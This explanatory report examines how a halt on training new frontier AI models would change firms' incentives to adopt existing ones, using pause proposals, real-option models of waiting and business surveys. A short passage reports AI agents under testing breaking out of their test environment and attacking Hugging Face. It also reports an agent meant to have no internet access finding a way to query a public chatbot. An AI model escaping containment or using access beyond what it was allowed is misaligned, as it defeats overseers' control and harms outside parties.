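# How a Halt on Training New AI Models Would Change Incentives to Adopt and Build on Existing Ones

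## What a training halt would stop, and why adoption might speed up or slow down

In a training halt, developers stop training AI models more capable than those that already exist, but companies may still run existing models and sell access to them. Campaigners have asked for a halt since 2023, mainly for safety reasons. In 2026, two of the leading developers, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), each stopped or delayed some of their training for a few weeks. No general halt is in force.

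Debate about a halt mostly concerns the dangers of future models, but a halt would also affect firms deciding how to use existing ones. Adoption means using an AI model regularly in a firm's work, as when an insurer has a model read incoming claims. Building on a model means making a product, tool or workflow that depends on someone else's model, as when a small software company sells that claims reader to insurers. Hardly any of these firms train frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. They buy access from the few companies that do. At first, a halt would leave them with the same models and change only their expectations for next year. It is unclear whether that would speed up or slow down adoption, and there are decent arguments for both.

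### Training and inference

Developers make a model in stages. In pretraining, a program feeds the model a very large body of text and other data and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The developer then copies the finished weights onto servers and runs the model there to answer requests. This last step is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights.

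A ban on training more capable models would not, by itself, stop the insurer from using the model it already uses. The insurer's software sends a claim form to the provider, which runs the model and returns an answer, and none of this requires any training. The insurer could still lose the model if the provider went out of business or retired it, which means shutting it down so that requests to it fail.

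Training and inference are harder to separate inside a lab. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, because the model has to produce attempts before anything can score them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI first responded by stopping frontier-model inference in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After another escape in September, OpenAI staff member Micah Carroll wrote that "all inference for our most capable models" remained stopped (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). That escape involved a model still in training and testing, so Carroll presumably meant internal use, not the models customers were paying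 for.

Fine-tuning is a harder case because it is a form of training. A developer or customer trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, such as the insurer's past claims. Developers often fix safety faults the same way, by training a model to refuse a newly discovered kind of harmful request. A rule against all training would stop both, leaving firms with faults that nobody was allowed to fix.

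The best-known call for a halt, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked for a narrower pause, covering only systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's best model at the time. It also called for research to turn to making existing systems more accurate, safe and transparent, among other things. But to an insurer that uses a model to read claims, a more accurate model is a more capable one. Whether adopters should still expect the product to change therefore depends on how strictly a halt separates repairs from improvements.

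Whether better products keep arriving also depends on how a rule measures capability. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI risk, describes a ban on models trained with more than a set amount of compute, or calculation. Smaller models would stay legal, perhaps under a regulator. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in that debate, predicted that labs would exploit such definitions by building models that have fewer parameters than GPT-4 but use them more efficiently. If Belrose is right, a compute limit would only slow the arrival of better products. A strict training halt, which limits capability itself, would stop it if someone could enforce the limit.

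### What people mean by a pause

David Manheim, who took part in the same debate, was surprised at how misleading its terms were, with many opponents arguing against something supporters had not proposed. An analyst of adoption has to separate at least five arrangements, which differ in what stays legal and in what a buyer can expect to find on the market in a year or two.

| Arrangement | Training of frontier models | Inference on released models | Fine-tuning and safety patches | Training of small models |
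|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite international ban | Stops everywhere, with no end date | Continues, unless the ban also covers deployment | Continue if the rules exempt them | Continues below a limit, which may have to fall over time |
| Moratorium with an end date | Stops until the date | Continues | Continue, if they do not amount to a more capable model | Continues |
| Pause by one company | Stops there, continues at rivals | Continues | Usually continue | Usually continues |
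| Pacing | Continues, at a slower rate of capability gains | Continues | Continue | Continues |
| Slower public releases | Continues | Continues | Continue | Continues |

**An indefinite ban.** In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support. It sets no end date. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown, which he thinks must last many years. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. His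 proposal is not a permanent ban, but many years is longer than most firms look ahead when they buy software, so a successful deal would seem close to permanent to a buyer such as an insurer.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill that has not become law, on 3 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The pause roughly matches a training halt, but the ban may not, because it covers deployment as well as development. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across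 a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A regulator who read that definition broadly could apply it to models that firms already use. Adoption of those models would then fall because the law forbade it, and firms' decisions about waiting or investment would matter little.

The 2023 letter asked for a **moratorium with an end date**. It called for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months by all key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures, but the organisers of a debate described by Astral Codex Ten could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause. Most people thought that labs already needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run. If so, buyers might see no gap in new releases.

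A longer moratorium would have a different problem. Chips would keep improving while training was halted, so labs could make one large jump in capability when the moratorium ended. Participants in the debate called this effect compute overhang and raised it as a danger to safety, but it also matters to adopters. A firm that expects a much better model on a known date has little reason to wait at the start of a five-year moratorium and a strong reason to wait in its last few months. However, the end date would be uncertain. Matthew Barnett pointed out in the debate that supposedly temporary moratoria, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, have become permanent.

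**A pause by one company.** On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Its reasons included the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have critical cyberattack abilities. Smaller training runs and work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in September, after an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further.

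Without being prompted by an incident, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay matters less to customers, who can keep using the models already on sale or buy a rival's new one.

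These episodes are poor tests of how a general halt would affect adoption, because buyers still had good reason to expect better models. In an August post quoted by the business blog SmarterX, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We still expect to ship great new models soon," and added that the pause affected later releases.

**Pacing** AI means slowing the rate of capability gains without stopping training. The term spread with Pacing the Frontier, a statement of 28 July 2026 signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, according to a count quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). The tools are meant for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI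 workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories also acknowledged that no single lab can realistically slow down alone (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). In September, several state lawmakers went further and called on the labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

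Amodei, the best-known advocate of pacing, does not support a halt. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then global coordination. He also thought the 2023 pause proposal had made little sense at the time because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

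His proposals do include a conditional halt. He wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. If no developer could meet the conditions, frontier training would stop until one did. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Under any of these schemes, a firm would still expect a better model, but later.

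**Slower public releases.** Labs would keep training new models but wait longer to release them. Paul Roetzer, the founder of SmarterX, expects something like this, with labs keeping their most powerful models for their own work, sharing them with selected partners and releasing them to everyone else after a delay. Most customers would see few new products, much as they would under a halt, but investors would see that the labs' technology was still improving. This difference matters because the case for faster adoption depends mainly on what customers expect, while the case for slower adoption depends heavily on what investors expect.

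### The two claims about adoption

The case for faster adoption starts from one-time costs. To put a model to work, the insurer must buy or write software, give the model access to claims data, test the results, train its staff and redesign the job around the new tool. The insurer cannot recover most of this integration cost if it changes its mind. If a much better model comes out six months later, the insurer may wish it had waited, or it may have to pay a migration cost, which is the cost of moving a working system from one model to another. A firm therefore has some reason to wait while models are improving quickly (economists would say that it holds a valuable option to wait). A halt would weaken that reason. The insurer would know that the models on sale would not get much better for some time, and it could spread the integration cost over more years of use. The software company that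 sells the claims reader would also benefit, because it could stop worrying that the next model would make its product unnecessary.

The Future of Life Institute is the named organization that comes closest to holding this view. Its 2023 letter promised a long "AI summer" in which people would enjoy what existing systems can do, developers would shape those systems to benefit everyone, and society would have time to adjust. The phrase is often used as shorthand for the benefits of a pause, but it is not a forecast that firms would adopt AI faster. The letter does not mention integration costs or waiting, and a society that took its time to adapt might well adopt more slowly. The argument from waiting is more worth testing because it is more specific than anything in the letter.

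The argument for slower adoption is that customers now pay only part of the cost. Investors cover much of the rest by funding vendor subsidies, meaning access or help sold below cost, and the salespeople and engineers whom vendors send to get customers started. Investors accept this expense because they expect later models to be worth far more and want the customers in place when those models arrive. After a halt, vendors would have to rely on what their present models can earn, and they might raise prices and withdraw their engineers. Some customers also run pilot projects that do not yet earn back their cost, hoping that a better model will make them worthwhile. After a halt, they would have to justify each project with the model they already have. There would also be no new models to take on tasks that today's models do too badly to be worth the trouble.

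This second argument is an inference from vendors' finances, and the same finances can support other conclusions. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, a September 2026 article from The Conversation that appeared in EconoTimes, suggests that a pause would give overstretched labs a chance to recover their costs and put profits ahead of progress. Putting profits first could either speed up or slow down adoption. A lab with no new model to train could spend more on selling its old ones, which would speed up adoption, or it could raise prices for customers who now depend on them, which would slow it down.

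Investors' behaviour so far is not much help either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay, less than two weeks after it listed on the stock market. Either the delay did not scare shareholders away, or other news outweighed it. But they were judging a delay of about six weeks at a company that still intends to train its next model. An indefinite halt would take away the future models that many of them are presumably paying for.

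A halt might also have little effect on adoption. SmarterX judged that OpenAI's August pause would have minimal direct impact on most business users, because the models already available to them were mostly good enough for everyday work. SmarterX was commenting on one company's pause, with new models still on the way. If its judgment also holds for a general halt, it weakens both claims, because firms that already have what they need are not waiting for something better and might keep paying even if the subsidies ended.

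Both claims can be true. One is mostly about what customers would want and the other is mostly about what vendors would offer, and a halt could easily make firms more eager to adopt while making adoption more expensive. The net result depends on the size of each effect. Estimating it requires working out when firms benefit from waiting, then checking whether they are waiting. The next step is to estimate the cost of replacing models and the value of a stable model to the people who build on it, followed by a comparison of what vendors and investors pay for today with what they would do once training stopped. The effects can then be combined, and the answer will probably differ between a bank and a start-up, and between a six-month moratorium and an indefinite ban.

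## Working out when a firm gains by waiting for a better model

Suppose a model on sale today could read the insurer's claims well enough to be useful, and a better one is expected in about a year. The insurer can adopt now and switch when the better model arrives, adopt now and keep the current model, or leave the claims to its staff for another year and start with the better model. A halt can make the insurer adopt sooner only if it would otherwise have waited, which a short calculation can determine.

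### A rule for one firm

Suppose the insurer plans H years ahead and integration costs I dollars. Today's model would earn the insurer v dollars a year, net of running costs. The better model arrives in T years and would earn it w dollars a year, but migrating to it costs R dollars. For simplicity, a dollar in four years counts the same as a dollar today.

An insurer that adopts now and upgrades later earns v for T years and w for the remaining years, and it pays both costs. Its total gain is

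vT + w(H − T) − I − R.

An insurer that waits earns nothing for T years, then earns w, and pays only the integration cost:

w(H − T) − I.

The difference is vT − R. So if the early adopter would upgrade, adopting now is better when vT is greater than R, meaning that today's model earns more before its successor arrives than the switch will cost. The integration cost drops out because the insurer pays it either way, and w drops out because an early adopter also gets the next model, paying only R to switch. So the usual reason for waiting, that the next model will be much better, doesn't affect this comparison.

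An early adopter upgrades only if the extra benefit over the remaining years, (w − v)(H − T), is greater than R. Otherwise it keeps the old model and gains vH − I.

In this invented example, the insurer plans four years ahead. Integration costs $1.0 million and migration costs $0.6 million. Today's model earns $0.5 million a year, and the better one, due in a year, would earn $0.8 million.

| Choice | Gain if a better model arrives in one year | Gain if none arrives |
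|---|---|---|
| Wait, then adopt the better model | 1.4 | Not possible |
| Adopt now and upgrade | 1.3 | Not possible |
| Adopt now and keep today's model | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |

With a halt, the insurer adopts at once instead of waiting a year, so the argument that a halt speeds up adoption is right about this firm. But the firm ends up worse off, because it gains 1.0 instead of the 1.4 it would have gained by waiting.

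A halt ends the waiting only if it pushes the better model far enough into the future. With v at 0.5 and R at 0.6, T must exceed 1.2 years. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would move the better model from twelve months away to a little over thirteen, which isn't enough. The insurer would keep waiting and adopt six weeks later than it would have otherwise. Six more weeks of use are worth about $58,000 to it, so a pause of that length changes its decision only if it was already within $58,000 of adopting. Unless many firms are that close, a pause of a few weeks will mostly prolong any existing waiting.

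The migration cost matters just as much. If R were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the insurer would adopt now whenever the better model was more than five months away, so a halt could not make it adopt sooner. A firm whose staff use a model through a chat subscription is close to this case. When the vendor switches to a new model, the firm pays for little more than retraining its staff.

A halt has the opposite effect on firms for which today's model isn't good enough. Suppose v is only 0.2. Four years of benefit come to 0.8, which doesn't cover the integration cost. If a better model is coming, this firm waits a year and then gains 1.4, as the insurer does, but under a halt it never adopts.

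If firms differ only in v, those above 0.6 adopt now whether or not there is a halt. The rest are waiting today. Under a halt, those between 0.25 and 0.6 would adopt at once, and those below 0.25 would give up. Over the four years, a halt adds one year of use at each firm in the middle group and removes three at each firm in the bottom group, so three firms have to adopt early to offset each one that gives up. Whether that many would depends on how many of the waiting firms already find today's models worth adopting, which can't be worked out from the algebra.

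### What uncertainty changes

The insurer in the example knows when the better model will arrive and what it will be worth, but real firms have to guess. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in a 1976 essay, reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983), that these guesses have an important and neglected influence on when firms adopt. A firm that is slow to adopt may have calculated, as in the example, that it expects to gain by waiting, even if the delay looks irrational to someone who assumes that technology won't improve.

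*The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) found some support for Rosenberg. According to *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of the field, uncertainty about technical progress discouraged the printed circuit board makers in the study from adopting the manufacturing process then on sale.

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) presents the best-known theory of waiting under uncertainty. Its opening example is a canal through the Everglades. If the government puts off the canal, it can still build it next year, but once the canal is built, the swamp cannot be restored. The government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin, because waiting lets it drop the project if the benefits turn out to be small. Waiting would have no value if the government could always recover its money.

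They work out how large the margin should be when the value of a project moves up and down at random and the firm can invest at any time. The firm should invest when the value reaches ε/(ε − 1) times the cost, where ε is the solution greater than 1 to

½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = r.

Here α is the expected yearly growth in the project's value, σ² is the variance of that growth, and r is the interest rate. If α is zero and σ² equals r, then ε is 2, and the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. McDonald and Siegel give the case where σ² and r are both 0.02, which by their figures makes the project half as variable as the stock market. The published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986), keeps the factor of two and allows for investors who dislike risk but hold a wide range of assets.

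A halt would lower this hurdle because the value of adopting would no longer tend to rise as models improved, and it would vary less. In McDonald and Siegel's example, the hurdle starts at 2.0 times the cost. It drops to about 1.2 times the cost if the firm expects the project's value to fall by 5% a year, or to about 1.6 times if the variance is halved instead.

But even under a halt, the insurer wouldn't know how many claims it will receive, whether a regulator will object, or whether its staff will use the tool. In the worked example, four years of benefit come to exactly twice the integration cost, so if this remaining uncertainty were as large as in McDonald and Siegel's case, the insurer would only just adopt. The comparison is loose, since their firm can put off its decision forever and the insurer plans only four years ahead. Still, some firms would probably keep waiting under a halt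 for reasons unrelated to the next model.

### A series of new models

Firms also expect more than one new model, and they change their expectations as time passes. Balcer and Lippman (1984) studied such a firm in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*. The firm buys the best technology on sale once its own has fallen far enough behind. If no advance comes for a while, it may revise its expectations and buy a product it had earlier passed over, even though the product hasn't changed.

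A training halt would be a very long period without an advance. On Balcer and Lippman's account, firms that didn't believe the announcement of a halt could still decide to adopt an existing model as months passed with nothing new on sale.

Balcer and Lippman also claimed that faster progress always makes a firm wait for a bigger gap between its own technology and the best available before buying. Kornish (1999), in *On optimal replacement thresholds with technological expectations*, found an error in their proof and gave a numerical counterexample. So we can't assume that slower progress will always bring adoption forward.

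In *Investment in technological innovations*, Grenadier and Weiss (1997) assumed that new technologies arrive at random times and vary randomly in value, and that adopting one generation makes a firm better at using the next. They found four strategies. A "compulsive" firm adopts every generation, while a "buy-and-hold" firm adopts the current one and stays with it. A "leapfrog" firm skips the current generation and adopts the next, as the insurer does when it waits. A "laggard" waits until the next generation appears, then buys the old one, perhaps at a discount.

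Under a permanent halt, buy-and-hold is the only one of these strategies that a firm new to AI can still follow. A laggard was waiting only for today's model to get cheaper, which it expected to happen when a better one was released. A halt prevents that release, so the laggard may keep waiting unless prices fall for some other reason.

### Piloting instead of waiting

Many firms that hold back from full adoption try a model on a small scale. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) adds this option to the choice between adopting and waiting. Gaurav Tewari is affiliated with Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI and business software, and may have a financial interest in the subject. The paper is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

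Tewari's firm makes decisions at two dates. The number m₀ measures how good the best AI is at the first date, and M measures how good it is at the second. The firm doesn't know M in advance but knows its average, μ. The firm's own capability, k₀, covers things like tidy data and trained staff. In each period that the system runs, the firm earns A × capability × quality of the AI, where A is the importance of the task. Full deployment costs I, which the firm can't get back, and δ discounts money that arrives at the second date. The choices are worth:

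- **Deploy now:** Ak₀m₀ − I + δA(k₀ + d)(m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀))
- **Wait:** δ × the average of max(Ak₀M − I, 0)
- **Pilot:** −p + δ × the average of max(A(k₀ + ℓ)M − I, 0)

A firm that deploys now earns money at both dates and gains d in capability from running the system. A pilot costs p and earns nothing at first, but it raises capability by ℓ. A firm that waits or pilots sees M before it decides whether to deploy, so it can decline if the new models are disappointing. Greater uncertainty about M therefore makes waiting and piloting more attractive. It doesn't change the expected gain from deploying now, which depends only on the average value of M.

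Upgrade capture, ρ, is the share of a later model's improvement that a system built today can use without a new integration. It plays a similar role to the migration cost in the insurer's calculation. Suppose the insurer can't pay to migrate, but its system gets a share ρ of the improvement for free. Adopting now is then better than waiting if vT > (1 − ρ)(w − v)(H − T). In the worked example, this requires ρ to be above about 0.44. The size of the next improvement matters again, because the early adopter no longer gets all of it.

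Tewari uses upgrade capture to work out when faster progress delays deployment. If the future frontier gets slightly better, a firm that waited benefits only in the cases where it goes on to deploy, whereas a firm that has already deployed benefits in every case but gets only the share ρ. Faster progress therefore makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying when

k₀ × (probability that Ak₀M > I) > ρ(k₀ + d).

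Tewari's baseline values are A = 1, k₀ = 0.8, I = 2, δ = 0.95, m₀ = 1, d = 0.2, ℓ = 0.4 and p = 0.12. With these values and a ρ of 0.2, the condition holds if the waiting firm has a better than 25% chance of deploying later. Tewari works out five cases:

| Average future frontier (today's is 1) | Upgrade capture | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Deploy |
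| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Pilot |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Deploy |

Firms that expect the same progress make different choices depending on how easily their systems can adopt a new model. Under the formulas, slower progress also doesn't push every firm in the same direction. A firm with an upgrade capture of 0.5, a case that Tewari doesn't report, runs a pilot if it expects a frontier of 2.4. At 1.8 it deploys now, because deploying is worth 0.130 and a pilot 0.117. At 1.4 it waits, because deploying would lose money. Pacing could hasten or delay this firm's deployment, depending on how much progress slowed.

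Tewari assumes that the frontier improves on average, so the paper doesn't cover a halt, but its formulas still work if M is set to today's value of 1. The following figures are new calculations, not Tewari's results. Deployment is worth 0.8 − 2 + 0.95, or −0.25. A pilot is worth −0.12 and waiting is worth 0, so the firm never deploys, however high its upgrade capture. All three deployments in the table were worthwhile only because the firm expected better models.

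The −0.25 depends on the integration cost and on how long the system will run, so the model can be used to support either side of the debate. With no progress, the firm earns 1.75 over the two periods, so it deploys if integration costs less than that. Suppose integration costs 1.5 instead of 2, with an average future frontier of 1.8 and an upgrade capture of 0.2. Without a halt, the firm pilots, which is worth 0.507, against 0.402 for deploying now. Under a halt, it deploys at once and gains 0.25. As with the insurer, adoption comes sooner and is worth less. A third period like the second would add about 0.90, making deployment under a halt worth about 0.65 even at the original integration cost.

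### Rivals and learning make waiting costly

The insurer in the worked example gains only $100,000 by waiting, and that figure leaves out two costs of delay. The insurer may lose customers to a rival that adopts first, and it misses a year of practice. If these costs total more than $100,000, it adopts now even without a halt, so a halt can't make it adopt sooner.

Hoppe's survey covers a large literature on rivalry. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, describes the basic trade-off, in which a firm that waits may pay less to adopt but gives up profits while its rival already has the technology. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, consider two firms that can respond to each other quickly. If one plans to adopt on the best date for going first, the other does better by adopting just before that date. The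 first firm can then move earlier still, and so on, until going first is worth no more than going second. But if there is little to gain by going first, both firms may adopt late.

The evidence on which effect is stronger is mixed. Hoppe cites a study of US newspapers in the 1960s which found that, where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to buy the new offset presses. That fits the idea that rivals push each other to adopt sooner. But an analysis of 50 product markets found that latecomers did better on average than pioneers, almost half of which failed. That analysis covers firms launching products, so it applies more to the software company selling a claims reader than to the insurer buying one.

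Today a latecomer can overtake an early adopter by starting with a better model. Under a halt, both would have the same models to choose from, so an early lead would last longer and firms would have more reason to hurry. But latecomers could still learn from other firms' mistakes. In some of the theoretical models that Hoppe surveys, firms hold back for this reason, each hoping that another will go first and show whether the technology is profitable. A halt might encourage such waiting, since what firms learned about an AI model would stay true for longer.

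Sellers can also take away the gain from waiting. *Technology Adoption with Multiple Alternative Designs and the Option to Wait* (Cabral and Dezső, 2006) analyzes a buyer choosing between two competing products that may each improve. If the buyer waits and only one improves, its seller can charge for the whole difference. The buyer gains from waiting only if both improve and their sellers have to compete on price. If each product has a 50% chance of improving in the next period, there is a 25% chance that both improve, whereas a buyer that commits now has a 50% chance of holding an improved product. The buyer therefore buys as soon as the product is worth having. With three sellers, the buyer can gain from waiting, because two may improve and undercut each other. The result probably doesn't rule out waiting for AI models, because AI has more than two sellers and the result assumes that buyers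 get all future versions of the product they choose.

Learning by doing is harder to account for, because a halt would remove part of its value. Suppose a year of practice with today's model would let the insurer earn an extra $50,000 a year from the better one. Over three years that comes to $150,000, which is enough to make the insurer adopt now. Under a halt, there would be no better model to practise for. The insurer would still adopt today's model because it earns more than it costs, but a firm that was using it at a loss to prepare for the next one would have less reason to continue.

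Firms also get better at using today's model with practice. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1994) assume in *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing* that such gains are limited for any one technology. In their model, output keeps growing in the long run only if the producer keeps switching to better technologies. If AI is similar, firms would keep improving for a while after a halt and then level off.

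Even under a halt, a firm might wait because integration itself may get cheaper as software firms write better connectors and consultants gain experience, neither of which requires training a new model. The insurer loses $500,000 for each year it waits under a halt, so it would wait a year only if it expected the integration cost to fall by more than half. A firm with less to gain from today's model would wait for a smaller fall.

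### How long firms expect the halt to last

This section has so far compared getting a better model in a year with getting no better model. A moratorium with an end date falls somewhere between these cases. McDonald and Siegel's hurdle doesn't help here because it doesn't depend on how close the end date is.

Suppose a moratorium lasts five years and a better model comes out the day it ends. A firm with the insurer's costs and benefits, always planning four years ahead, would adopt without waiting at any point in the first 3.8 years. After that, the better model would be less than 1.2 years away, so the firm would wait. Most firms like the insurer would have adopted by then, so the waiting would mainly affect new firms and new uses of AI.

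A short moratorium can delay adoption or bring it forward, depending on when the next model was due. Suppose a government imposes a six-month moratorium just as a better model is about to come out. The model is now six months away, well under the 1.2 years at which waiting stops being worthwhile, so the insurer waits throughout and adopts six months late. If the model had been a year away and the moratorium pushed it back to eighteen months, the insurer would adopt at once.

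Firms could start waiting earlier if compute overhang led to a large jump in capability. With w at 0.8, a firm that can't migrate and has no upgrade capture starts waiting 1.5 years before the better model arrives. If the jump doubled w to 1.6, it would start 2.75 years before, more than half of a five-year moratorium. The size of the jump makes no difference to a firm that can migrate at a cost of 0.6. But a larger jump might also make migration harder, which would lengthen the wait for firms that can migrate.

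Firms might not trust the date, or might not be given one. Suppose the insurer thinks there is an even chance that the halt will collapse and a better model will appear in six months. Otherwise, it expects the halt to outlast its four-year plan. Waiting six months to find out costs the insurer $250,000 in lost benefit, but gives it an even chance of avoiding the $600,000 migration cost, which is worth $300,000 on average. So it waits, even though the halt may well last for years. It would adopt at once only if it put the chance of a collapse below about 42%.

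Balcer and Lippman's result suggests that many firms would eventually adopt an existing model, as each month without a new one made the halt seem less likely to collapse. But that depends on how governments run the halt. If they had to renew it every six months, and each renewal seemed to have even odds, the insurer would face the same choice each time and might still be waiting long after it would have adopted under a fixed five-year term.

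## Checking whether firms are in fact waiting

A halt can speed up adoption only if many real firms are like the insurer, which could use today's model profitably but is waiting for the next one. Signs of waiting might appear in the reasons firms give for not using AI, in what they invest, and in how adoption changes when a new model comes out.

All of this evidence is hard to interpret. Managers know why their firms have held back, but most surveys offer them a short list of reasons that may not include the right one. Investment figures show what firms spent but not why. If adoption jumps after a release, some of the new users may have been waiting for that model, while others may have had no use for the previous one.

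As the insurer example showed, a halt would lead firms to adopt today's models if they find them good enough but are waiting for a better one, and would keep firms that don't yet find them good enough from adopting. Counting both groups as "waiting" would not show how a halt would affect adoption.

### The reasons non-users give

The largest source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, for which the US Census Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses. The Bureau added extra questions about AI between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses, or around 10%, responded, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. They found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, and they expected the share to reach 22% within six months.

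The Bureau also asked firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months why they had none. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports the main answers for that state, where 56.4% of firms had no such plans. Firms could pick more than one reason. The last column, calculated for this report, shows each answer as a share of all firms.

| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share of firms with no plans | Share of all firms |
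|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% | 36% |
| Lack of knowledge | 22% | 12% |
| Privacy or security | 22% | 12% |
| Technology not mature enough | 13% | 7% |
| Too expensive | 7% | 4% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 6% | 3% |

Most of these firms don't seem to be waiting. They see no use for AI in their business, and a halt would not give them one. It might remove their best chance of finding one, since a later model could do work that today's models can't.

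The 13% who call the technology immature come closest to waiting, but a halt would probably keep most of them from adopting it. Some firms, though, may mean that the claims software built around a model is immature, and developers could keep improving that software during a halt.

The better model the insurer is waiting for is a year away, so it would have said that it had no plans for the next six months. Smith's list of reasons doesn't include waiting for a better model, so the insurer might have ticked "not mature enough" as the closest option. The 13% could therefore include some firms that would adopt if training halted.

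Other waiting firms may not have been asked for their reasons. The Bureau asked only firms that were not planning to use AI in the next six months, and in North Carolina, 21.2% of firms did not know whether they would. That group could include firms that are watching the next few releases before deciding, as well as firms that have barely thought about AI.

The size of the undecided group matters because, in the insurer example, three waiting firms had to adopt early to offset each one that gave up. Suppose a halt made all of the 7% give up on AI when they would otherwise have adopted a better model. To offset them, about 22% of all firms would have to adopt early, which is roughly every firm that answered "don't know". The example uses invented costs, so the real ratio could be much lower, but the calculation shows how many undecided firms might have to be waiting for better models if a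 halt is to speed up adoption overall.

These answers come from only one state. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* puts the national share of firms with no plans to use AI at 56.2%, almost the same as the state's. It compares use and plans nationally but not firms' reasons, so the national share calling AI immature could be somewhat different.

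Surveys in other countries had similar results. The Bank of Canada (2026) found that firms not adopting AI most often said it was not useful for their operations. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, the most common reasons were no identified need and limited AI skills.

European figures give a rough upper limit on the share of firms without AI that are waiting for a better version. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, reports barriers only for firms that considered AI and decided against it. These made up 11.1% of the EU firms covered in 2025, according to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*. A firm that has never considered using AI can hardly be waiting for the next model, so the share of all covered firms that have no AI and are waiting is probably below 11%. About 70% of the firms that considered AI and decided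 against it cited a lack of expertise, which a new model might not fix. The statistics leave out the financial sector and firms with fewer than ten workers, so the insurer would not be in them.

Executives' expectations are stronger evidence against widespread waiting. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of firms already used some form of AI and 75% expected to use it over the next three years. A firm waiting for a model due in a year should expect to be using AI within three. Yet the expected rise is only six percentage points, or about a fifth of the firms without AI. Unless many current users plan to stop, no more than about a fifth of non-users can be waiting in the way the insurer is, and some of those may just be slow to adopt.

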